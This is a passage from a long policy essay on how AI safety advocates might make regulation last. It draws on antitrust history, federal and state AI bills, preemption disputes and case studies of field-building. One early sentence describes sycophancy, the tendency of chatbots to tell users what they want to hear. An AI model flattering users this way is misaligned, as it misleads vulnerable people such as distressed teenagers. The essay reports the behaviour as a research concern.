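Unions could offer the most experience of organising. They have members in almost every district and know how to protect employees who speak up. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, and the American Federation of Teachers is among the backers of Guardrails Alliance. But alignment doesn't protect jobs, because an AI system that reliably does what an employer wants is a better replacement for the employee. An alliance with labour would therefore shift some attention from whether a model obeys to which tasks it can take over.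 Unions and safety advocates have more overlap in the research they need than in their politics, because a model that can do a programmer's job unsupervised for days might also be able to hack or do AI research unsupervised.

Child-safety groups bring parents from both parties and can point to identifiable victims. Addressing their concerns would require testing chatbots over weeks of conversation, since a chatbot may respond well to a distressed teenager's first message and badly to the five-hundredth. Alignment researchers already study part of this problem, which they call sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise when training rewards answers that people like. The risk for safety advocates is that a legislature could require age checks, claim to have dealt with AI, and take no further action.

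AI ethics researchers have no political money, as Gage notes, but they have university posts and long experience of measuring harm in systems that people already use. Like safety researchers, they want audits, incident reports and outside access to models. They would also want the law to cover the small hiring and lending programs that compute thresholds leave out. Covering these programs would protect more people now, but a small agency might then have thousands of systems to inspect and little time for the most capable ones.

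Opponents of data centres have the most votes and would change the agenda most. A local ban may just move the data centre to another county, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model. If enough places adopted bans, they could slow the growth of training compute, which advocates of a pause would welcome. Anthropic probably wouldn't, because it needs data centres as much as OpenAI does.

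## What makes a rule last: courts, agencies and repeal

When a rule's supporters lose an election, whether the rule survives depends on who can undo it and how much work that takes. A president can cancel an executive order in an afternoon, but reversing a line of Supreme Court decisions may take a generation of new justices.

### How officials undo each kind of rule

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Antitrust example |
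|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Any later president | Biden's 2021 competition order |
| Guidelines | Agency heads | Their successors | The merger guidelines of 1982, 2010 and 2023 |
| Agency rule | An agency, after public comment | The agency, after public comment; a court; Congress | The 2024 ban on non-compete agreements |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress and the president; courts can narrow it | The Sherman Act of 1890 |
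| Supreme Court precedent | A majority of the justices | A later majority; Congress, if the case was about a statute | The consumer welfare standard |

Agency rules can be hard to repeal because an agency must follow the same steps to withdraw a rule as to make one: publish a proposal, answer the public's comments and justify its decision. In 1981 Reagan's officials dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm sued, since insurers pay for crash injuries, and two years later the Supreme Court held that the officials had not adequately explained their decision. But a court can also strike down a rule if Congress never gave the agency the power to make it. That has been easier to argue since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

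Statutes last because Congress finds it hard to pass anything, including a repeal, but they can still lose their force. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 was meant to stop suppliers from giving chain stores better prices than small shops. Courts have narrowed it considerably since the 1980s (Auer and Radic, *The Legacy of Neo-Brandeisianism*), and the federal agencies all but stopped enforcing it. But it was never repealed, so Lina Khan's FTC could use it to sue a large alcohol distributor in December 2024, the agency's first such case in more than twenty years.

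### Why the Chicago School outlived its presidents

Chicago's ideas took the most durable form in the table. After *Sylvania* and *Sonotone*, every federal judge had to work within the new approach, even those who disliked it. Reversing it required a suitable case, several years of appeals and five sympathetic justices.

Few people in power wanted to challenge the consumer welfare standard. In 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously extended its strict test for below-cost pricing to companies that bid up the price of raw materials to drive out rivals. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, both appointed by the Democrat Bill Clinton, joined the opinion. Clinton's Justice Department had sued Microsoft in 1998 without challenging the standard, and Barack Obama's officials raised the thresholds for scrutinizing mergers in 2010. Democrats often enforced antitrust law more vigorously than Republicans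 did, but they had mostly learned the same economics and argued in the same terms.

The standard also left room for judges to disagree. Auer and Radic, who work at the International Center for Law & Economics and are hostile to the neo-Brandeisians, think it survived because courts could update it as economists learned more. One judge could focus on current prices and another on future innovation without either rejecting the law's purpose. Robert Bork was vague about whose welfare counted, which was a weakness in his scholarship but probably helped the standard survive.

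Precedent is less secure in antitrust than in most statutory fields. The Sherman Act is so general that the Supreme Court treats its own readings of it as open to revision, as it said when it overturned older rules in 1997 and 2007. The Chicago School benefited from that freedom. The neo-Brandeisians could too, but Republican appointees held six of the Court's nine seats throughout Khan's time at the FTC.

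### Kovacic's warning

In the summer of 2021, as Khan took office, the law professor and former FTC chair (2008–2009) William Kovacic asked whether her movement could make its changes last. In an essay that ProMarket excerpted, he called the movement's rise a striking achievement. Its advocates had built a new community of commentators, bypassed the antitrust establishment and won senior posts within about five years.

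He then asked "Will it stick?", a test from Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who studied how governments use history. They had found that officials mostly misjudge what is feasible. An official may choose a good policy and still lack the staff, evidence or legal authority to carry it out. Kovacic thought that earlier antitrust reformers had failed in this way, and that inattention to their failures might be the new movement's greatest weakness. For example, in 1972 the FTC accused the leading breakfast cereal makers of sharing a monopoly, a novel theory, and it dismissed the case almost ten years later without obtaining any remedy.

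Kovacic said he was not neutral. The reformers regarded his years leading the FTC as a disgrace, and he sat unpaid on the advisory board of an institute at George Mason whose donors included Amazon, Facebook and Google. But he made a prediction that can now be checked against five years of events.

### The neo-Brandeisian programme since 2021

Biden signed an order on competition in July 2021 with 72 initiatives for more than a dozen agencies. Trump revoked it in August 2025, but some of its results survived because agencies had already acted under other laws. For example, the order had told health officials to let shops sell hearing aids without a prescription. Congress had required such a rule in 2017, the Food and Drug Administration issued it in 2022, and revoking the order did not affect it.

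The order also encouraged the FTC to restrict non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. In April 2024 the commission voted 3 to 2 to ban nearly all of them, a rule that would have covered about 30 million workers. The law professor John Kirkwood calls it the first major competition rule in the agency's 110-year history. The agency had written few such rules partly because its power to do so was uncertain. That August a federal judge in Texas held that it lacked this power and set the rule aside two weeks before it was due to take effect. Kirkwood, writing after Khan had left, still hoped an appeal might revive the rule. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, dropped the appeal in September 2025 and said the agency would challenge non-competes one company at a time, starting with a pet cremation business.

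Kovacic's warning fits the non-compete rule. Khan had argued in 2020 that agencies should rely more on general rules and less on individual lawsuits, but this rule rested on a short, disputed clause in the FTC's founding statute. The same judge might have rejected a narrower rule too, because it would have relied on the same clause.

The 2023 merger guidelines did better, although only the order was easier to cancel. In February 2025 Ferguson told his staff that the guidelines would remain in effect. He reasoned that businesses and courts would stop taking guidelines seriously if every administration rewrote them. Khan and Jonathan Kanter had also made them easier to keep by tying them to old Supreme Court decisions and restoring thresholds close to those of the Reagan years. However, keeping the guidelines does not oblige an agency to sue, and a later chair could still withdraw them.

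The large lawsuits had mixed results:

- **Google's search engine.** Trump's Justice Department sued in 2020 and Kanter's team took the case to trial. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. A year later he barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed.
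- **Google's advertising technology.** Kanter sued in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the tools that websites use to sell advertising space.
- **Meta.** The FTC sued in 2020, under Republican leadership, over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove a monopoly in the present, and that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed.

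Khan and Kanter had attacked the consumer welfare standard, but Kirkwood notes that across their whole docket they never knowingly brought a case that would have hurt consumers for the sake of small businesses or democracy. This weakens the movement's claim to have changed the law. They won against Google with arguments that an earlier Democratic administration could have made. In the Meta case, the market changed faster than the litigation moved, which is a further risk of relying on courts.

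Part of the movement has shifted to the states. Washington and Colorado passed laws in 2025 requiring companies to send them copies of federal merger filings, and California made it easier to sue businesses that set prices with shared software. States can also continue a case after the federal government settles. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, a week into the trial. Most of the states that had joined the suit continued the case, and a jury found against the company the following month.

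Stacy Mitchell, an ally of Khan's, takes this as evidence that the movement is as strong as ever, according to a summary in ProMarket's *The Future of the Neo-Brandeisian Movement*. In the same series, Michelle Meagher urges the movement to build an archive to keep its ideas available to the public. Auer and Radic, writing while Khan was still in office, expected the movement's influence to be short-lived, at least in the United States. They noted that the Chicago School had produced new economic findings, one of which helped earn George Stigler a Nobel prize, while the neo-Brandeisians mostly returned to older ideas. They also thought the neo-Brandeisians were driving away people they would need by attacking moderate scholars who agreed with much of their programme.

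So far, the hostile verdict on the neo-Brandeisian revival is more accurate about federal doctrine, and the friendly verdict is more accurate about enforcement. No court has abandoned the consumer welfare standard, but administrations of both parties have pursued the largest technology companies. The parts of the revival that lasted relied on old statutes and precedents and had support from officials in both parties. The comparison with the Chicago school is uneven, though, because Chicago's allies held office for far longer than Khan did.

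### The 2023 AI order

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, from 30 October 2023 until Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The order required developers to report large training runs under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national security. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting rule for developers, which would have required a formal process to repeal. The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed.

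As with the competition order, only what had been established outside the order survived. The government's AI testing centre remained, under a new name and with different instructions. California copied the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations into SB 53, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. Trump's order of June 2026 sets up federal reviews of new frontier models, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes them as voluntary, so a later president could drop them just as easily.

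### Attempts to override state AI laws

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can do this by statute because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones, from a moratorium, which temporarily suspends the states' power to regulate and need not put anything in its place.

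The Senate removed a moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025, and that December House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that both attempts failed because they offered no meaningful federal standard in exchange. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but a separate preemption bill would ordinarily need 60 votes, so its supporters would have to offer the other party something.

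The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the steps. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement, which suggested that a law like Colorado's AI Act was invalid where it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state law. That seems right for the order and the statement, since neither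 is a statute and the FTC had not issued a binding rule.

But the threat of a lawsuit can weaken a rule even if the legal argument behind it is poor. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 act in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced it with a milder law based on notices to the public, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, because Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it and the state had already delayed it. The original act had the statutory footing that AI safety advocates want, but it did not last long enough to be tested.

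### The House and Senate bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. In return, the bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The Office of Representative Trahan (2026) said in an FAQ that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

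Safety advocates liked the first half of this bargain better than the second. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption, as written, would do more harm than good. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that it would turn a floor into a ceiling.

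The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The announcement from Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes it as a risk-based national framework. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas that state frontier laws cover, which are transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce their general laws and regulate businesses that use AI. AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

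Senate negotiators considered a stronger bill, with a duty to design models to prevent catastrophes and a federal power to block a release, which the company could contest in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes the duty as one of showing reasonable precautions, much like the duty in SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed. The Senate bill, too, would have overridden state laws. The talks had stopped by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said his committee could not take up a bill before the short session after the election.

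### After the midterm elections

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats will then control both chambers. On 19 November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use "floor preemption", under which a state law would remain in force if it protected people better than the federal one.

This would answer the main objection, but somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required companies to report all serious security failures within 15 days, while a state required reports within 72 hours but only when somebody was hurt. The state deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more failures. Unless Congress says how to compare them, a company could spend years arguing in court about which law is more protective.

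Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee again, published an AI safety framework in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), government scientists would set standards for frontier models and revise them over time. Government and outside testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. Cantwell has not yet published a bill or settled the penalties.

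AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a public letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked Chuck Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, for an AI plan they could begin on their first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a robust system of outside evaluation, a special committee on AI, and perhaps a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. Van Hollen replied by proposing mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

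Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, fault Schumer for holding much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI in private. They object on democratic grounds, but open hearings also matter legally, because judges sometimes consult the record of what legislators meant. Bork built his theory of the Sherman Act on such a record.

The numbers in the Senate still favour delay. Hickenlooper's letter says that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even then they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and, if every senator voted, eleven to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,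 thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the elections to end the differences among states. A law passed with votes from both parties would at least be harder to repeal.

### What would give AI rules staying power

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have AI safety statutes, but the US federal government does not. In September 2026, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to require more than disclosure. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), called for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

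A statute needs an agency with staff who understand it. Auer and Radic expect Europe's and Britain's new digital competition laws to last partly because they have dedicated enforcement staff. The British unit was due to grow from 70 people in 2022 to 200 by the end of 2024, and the European Union had 80 people enforcing its law. Such staff acquire expertise and defend their work when ministers change. Trahan's office put the American AI testing centre's budget at only $15 million. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. Fixed terms might also help, but they protect officials less than they once seemed to, as Trump's dismissal of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 showed.

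People outside the government can keep a law enforced if they can sue. Private plaintiffs kept enforcing the antitrust laws when officials lost interest, because a winner collects three times the damages. California's SB 53 gives private plaintiffs no such right to sue. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the federal attorney general could seek penalties, as could state attorneys general who opted in, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). State enforcement would be a useful safeguard, since some states will usually have leaders who disagree with the president. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

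Private lawsuits are hard to bring under a law meant to prevent disasters, because federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and somebody who merely fears a future catastrophe would probably fail to show one. Private lawsuits also give judges opportunities to weaken a law. The Chicago School gained from *Sylvania* and *Sonotone*, both of which were private suits.

Auditors would have a financial reason to defend a rule that requires audits. Illinois has created some demand for audits. The June draft would have created more through federally licensed "independent verification organizations", according to a summary from the Office of Representative Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act kept the idea. But an auditor that depends on a few large developers for its income also has a reason to be lenient with them. Insurers have more reason to be strict, because they lose money when something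 goes wrong, and State Farm's lawsuit shows that they may even sue to protect a safety rule. But insurers have little stake in frontier AI so far. None of the three state laws requires developers to buy insurance, and in 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Court decisions are the rarest kind of support. California's case against OpenAI could produce one. The case relies on general law, so a ruling would probably survive a federal statute that displaced only laws about AI. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts in California. It would become a precedent only if an appeals court upheld it in a published opinion, which could take years.

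### The danger of fixing a test too early

Each of these supports would also protect a bad rule. If Congress had passed a compute threshold in 2023 and barred states from adopting their own, developers could have kept training more capable models below the threshold while Congress argued about changing it. The consumer welfare standard lasted for decades while, according to Khan and others, its assumptions about new competitors stopped fitting the largest companies.

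Europe has had the opposite problem, a durable duty without a finished test for compliance. The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that sort job applicants. Companies were supposed to comply by following technical standards, but the standards were not ready in time. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. The missing standards gave legislators a good reason for the postponement, but industry had also lobbied for more time.

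Congress has usually avoided settling such questions all at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed earlier technologies and found that major preemption laws typically had support from both parties and rarely covered a whole field. The best time to preempt seemed to be after state laws began to conflict but before they were deeply entrenched. Frontier AI is a national market, which favours a single federal law. However, California, New York and Illinois have copied so much from one another that developers face little conflict yet. The differences between their laws, such as the Illinois audits, may also show which requirements work.

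The most promising design puts the duty in a statute and has an agency set, and regularly revise, the test for meeting it. The Clean Air Act, which the Center for American Progress offers as a model of a federal floor, works this way for common pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency must set limits that protect public health and review them every five years. An AI law could require developers to show that their models are acceptably safe, and have an agency update the evaluations and thresholds on a fixed schedule. An unsympathetic administration could still neglect the work. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed its five-year deadline, and health and environmental groups have had to sue, as the act allows, to force the reviews.

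## How much the support structures explain

The groups that sue over missed clean-air deadlines show that organised people can keep a rule working, but they don't show that organising gets rules adopted. Law and economics had journals, courses and patient donors, but its conclusions also suited large companies, and it matured while Republican presidents were choosing new justices and the economy was in trouble. If those circumstances explain most of its influence, AI safety advocates who copy the journals and courses could have less influence than they expect.

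### Teles's case for organisation

In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, Steven Teles argues that conservatives in the 1970s needed to do more than win elections and wait for justices to retire. He disputes the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 argument that the Supreme Court never strays for long from the views of whoever governs the country. Teles thinks voters could not easily influence the law schools and professional bodies where liberals had entrenched themselves. The number of full-time law professors, for example, grew by nearly 250 percent between 1962 and 1977, according to the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative quarterly. Law schools were therefore hiring fastest just as law students were moving left, and many of those professors stayed for decades, whoever was president.

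Teles's best evidence is the failure of the regional law firms that conservatives set up in the 1970s to counter the liberal public interest firms, such as the Pacific Legal Foundation on the conservative side. Businesses funded them, but they mostly filed briefs in other people's cases, on subjects their patrons cared about. They worked far from Washington, where most of the important decisions were made. Their patrons also tended to stop supporting free markets when a government intervention favoured them.

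In 1980 the lawyer Michael Horowitz wrote a scathing report on these firms for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative donor. He recommended that conservatives specialise by issue, depend less on business and find causes that would attract idealistic young lawyers. Several foundations moved their money accordingly. The Institute for Justice, founded in 1991, made its name by challenging regulations that kept African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers from working. It and another newcomer, the Center for Individual Rights, regularly got important cases before the Supreme Court, which the earlier firms had rarely managed.

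The two generations of firms are useful to compare because they had similar donors and beliefs. But the second generation also argued before a friendlier Court, to which Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed five justices by the end of 1991. Better organisation probably explains why the second generation brought better cases, but it is harder to say how many of those cases it would have won in 1975.

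The donors made what Teles calls spread bets, paying for many different projects and then giving more to those that worked, rather than following a master plan. Levine adds in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that liberal legal scholarship and advocacy had far more money than the conservatives did, especially if one counts the salaries of liberal law professors. A bigger budget therefore can't explain the conservatives' gains.

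Law and economics fits Teles's argument less well than the law firms do. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books observes that the field had little organisation yet became the most successful part of the movement, and credits its simple model, which professors could use to produce the articles they needed for tenure. In a set of replies to Teles archived with Farrell's *Law and Economics* (2018), one contributor similarly argues that law schools had come to value research more, and that a field with ready-made methods benefited "by a kind of historical accident". These critics understate how much Henry Manne organised, but they are right that fewer people would have taken his courses if the method had not been useful to them.

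### Rival explanations of the antitrust turn

The decline of antitrust is a better test because scholars have counted the cases. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) reports that the Justice Department brought at least 221 cases about monopolies, exclusionary practices and restrictions on dealers between 1955 and 1979, or about nine a year, but 22 between 1980 and 1997, or just over one a year.

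Lancieri and his co-authors found no sign that voters wanted weaker antitrust enforcement. Congress mostly strengthened the antitrust statutes in those years, and few nominees told senators that they planned to weaken enforcement. At his 1990 confirmation hearing, David Souter agreed that the Sherman Act was meant to prevent the consolidation of economic power. He then voted against enforcement in 20 of the 23 antitrust cases he heard on the Supreme Court. The law professor Eleanor Fox, writing in ProMarket, praises the article's findings on corporate influence but disputes its suggestion that judges and regulators hid their real views. A justice can sincerely favour strong antitrust law and still find most plaintiffs' claims weak.

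Lancieri and colleagues conclude that academic ideas mattered mainly where they coincided with the interests of big business. They object to the usual explanation, that judges and officials adopted better economics, because economics later changed and most judges did not follow. By the 1990s, newer models based on game theory had largely displaced Chicago's simpler ones in universities, and many of the newer models supported more enforcement.

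Businesses had reasons to act. Large companies' pre-tax profits fell from a peak of 16 percent of assets in 1966 to an average of 9.4 percent in the early 1970s, imports were rising, and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. Companies also found new ways to exert influence. In 1974 unions had 2.3 political action committees, which raise money for candidates, for every corporate one, but by 1985 companies had 4.4 for every union one. Outside groups filed an average of 0.41 briefs per Supreme Court antitrust case before 1976 and 4.35 per case after that, most of them against enforcement. But Lancieri and colleagues concede they have "no smoking gun" connecting the money to the decisions.

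Jonathan Baker, a law professor and former FTC economist, questions the theory that big business captured antitrust policy. He argues in ProMarket that companies mostly lobby Congress and industry regulators, and that an agency covering the whole economy is harder to capture. Workers, farmers and small businesses had also influenced policy before the 1970s, and Baker thinks the capture theory doesn't explain why only big business managed to organise. He also lists newer economic ideas that led to more enforcement, including the analysis of network effects behind the government's case against Microsoft. In Baker's own theory, competing interest groups tacitly settled on antitrust in the 1940s as a way to share the gains from growth. A centre-right coalition later replaced the centre-left one and pursued the same goal with less intervention.

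Bush, Glick and Lozada (2025), in *Antitrust's Right Turn in the Late 1970s*, respond to both articles. They agree that business captured antitrust policy but think "big business" is too broad a term. Some oil, tobacco and chemical companies had supported Franklin Roosevelt during the New Deal, partly because they employed relatively few people and could afford higher wages. That alliance ended in the 1970s, and financial firms took the lead. Between 1972 and 1981, American shares lost about 18 percent of their value after inflation, having gained 43 percent in the previous decade, and ten-year government bonds lost 39 percent. Bush, Glick and Lozada argue that weaker antitrust law was one of several ways to restore the incomes of the rich after these losses, along with weaker unions and lower taxes.

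Bush and colleagues disagree with Baker partly because they misread him. They say that he attributes the change to "value-neutral" economics, but his own summary attributes it to the new governing coalition. The timing is also a problem for their theory. They show that finance had a motive in the 1970s, but their evidence of its power comes mostly from later. Finance's share of the economy grew from 4.9 percent in 1980 to 8.3 percent in 2006, after the Supreme Court had decided *Sylvania* in 1977.

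The other explanations also fit the dates poorly. A statistical study that Lancieri and colleagues cite finds that the Justice Department's civil antitrust cases fell to a lower level around 1972, its merger cases around 1974 and its cases against agreements between companies around 1981. The first drop came before the oil shock, Robert Bork's book, Manne's first course for judges and the creation of most corporate political committees. These dates are approximate, but a decline in stages over nine years probably had more than one cause.

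The arrival of Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist in January 1972 best explains the timing of the Court's turn. But appointments can't fully explain the turn, because the Court moved further towards defendants in antitrust than towards business in general. Something specific to antitrust must have influenced the justices, most likely Chicago's scholarship, since Powell cited it. Business support probably did more to keep the approach in place after economists had begun to doubt it.

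Chicago's own scholars used political channels as well as persuasion. In December 1980 Richard Posner and George Stigler sent Reagan's transition team a memo called "Throttling Back on Antitrust". They advised the new administration to avoid Congress and weaken enforcement through appointments and budget cuts. The administration did much of what the memo recommended, though nobody has shown that the memo had any effect.

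The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of organisation from that of business influence, because companies paid for part of the organisation. Lancieri and colleagues count Manne's course for judges as one of business's methods, and its measured effect on antitrust rulings is too uncertain to separate the two. The neo-Brandeisians also benefited from conditions that Barry Lynn's small group did not create. Melamed (2020), in *Antitrust Law and Its Critics*, lists rising populism and unease about big technology companies among the causes of the revival.

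### The trouble with studying winners

Suppose a hundred movements try to change the law and ten succeed. All ten had a journal, a training programme and a patient donor, so anyone who studies only those ten will conclude that this support works. But their histories can't show how many of the ninety failed movements had the same support. If sixty did, only 10 of the 70 movements with this support succeeded, or 14 percent. If five did, the rate would be 10 of 15, or 67 percent.

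Charles Epp partly avoided this problem by including India, where rights claimants had sympathetic judges but a weak support structure, and made little progress. Teles included the failed law firms. But both explained change in a few countries and institutions, and neither could say how often a well-organised movement fails.

Luke Muehlhauser looked at a wider range of cases in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He chose fields partly because they resembled research on AI risk as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He read or skimmed more than fifty books. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, spending less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

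| Field | Main source of money | What else helped or hindered it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and a federal agency, $10–20 million by 1980 | American doctors neglected medical ethics | 84 percent of medical schools required a course by 1984 |
| Neoliberalism | Business and a few large donors | It suited wealthy backers; stagflation discredited its rivals | The dominant economic outlook in America and Britain by 1980 |
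| Care of the elderly (geriatrics) | A small number of large funders; one foundation gave $451 million by 2012 | An ageing population | Growth of an existing specialty |
| Environmentalism | Mostly many small donors | A surge of public concern | Major federal laws in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Cryonics | Philanthropists | Hostile scientists; doubtful feasibility | About 250 people frozen in half a century |
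| Molecular nanotechnology | Philanthropists | Hostile scientists; doubtful feasibility | Little funding or scientific interest |

Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. He also found that fields differ enormously in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort and how much from outside events. The first conclusion deserves some caution, because an organisation that funds field-building would like it to be true, and fields with well-documented histories are more likely to have succeeded. However, he does report failures and repeatedly warns that his impressions may be wrong.

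His account of the conservative legal movement follows Teles closely, so it is not independent confirmation. He stresses that the movement's donors criticised their own strategy and changed it. He also repeats Teles's warning that the worst mistake would be to make "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations, because the Federalist Society and the others were responses to particular weaknesses. Many of the benefits were by-products, such as the friendships that judges and professors made at Manne's courses.

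A new field's influence can depend heavily on what established groups neglect, as it did in American bioethics. For most of the twentieth century, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. When courts and government commissions needed experts on transplants and the end of life, they turned to the philosophers and theologians who had been working on these questions. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept their authority, and bioethicists had much less influence. AI safety faces something closer to the European situation, because AI companies work on the subject themselves and employ many of its researchers, and American law lets them write their own safety frameworks.

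### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, is a proposal to build tiny machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom. Both fields have had devoted advocates for decades but have hardly grown.

Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had antagonized scientists in neighbouring fields in similar ways. They appealed to the general public before doing much technical work, and the press gave them a lot of attention. Cryobiologists and chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly assumed that it had brought large grants. The advocates also wrote dismissively about these scientists, whom they needed as recruits and colleagues.

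The specialists then shut them out. According to a history by a cryonics advocate, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate. Chemists and materials scientists did not need such measures against Drexler. The national nanotechnology programme that President George W. Bush backed in 2003 funded more practical work and largely excluded him.

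The simplest explanation for both failures is that the ideas may not work. Muehlhauser says this could be the entire reason, and he is very unsure whether the quarrels made any difference. Two cases are too few to tell whether bad ideas or the quarrels were to blame.

Early AI safety had some of the same habits, and much of its writing was for the public or its own members. Its standing among machine-learning researchers improved after 2022, when two of their most respected colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, publicly took up its concerns. Organisers had spent years preparing papers and people for that moment, but they did not build the systems, such as ChatGPT, that made the worry look less fanciful. Cryonics never had a comparable technical advance.

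### Ideas that make their backers richer

Muehlhauser's most important caution is about neoliberalism. He suggests that the biggest single reason for its success may be that lower taxes and lighter regulation benefit large companies and rich people, who can afford to promote them. Supporters of free markets were a marginal group when twenty-six scholars met in 1938 to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. Friedrich Hayek later persuaded donors to invest in professors and intellectuals for the long term, and a worked-out alternative was ready by the time stagflation arrived in the 1970s. People who want to build a movement are fond of this story, but the same methods might do much less for an idea without wealthy backers. The historian Rick Perlstein was blunter in one of the replies archived with Farrell, writing that interests have "much more motor force in politics" than ideas.

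Environmentalism is the main counter-example. Its benefits were spread thinly over the whole population, and it often obstructed large companies. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who named pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. Congress responded while the movement was still poorly organised, with only two full-time lobbyists in 1969.

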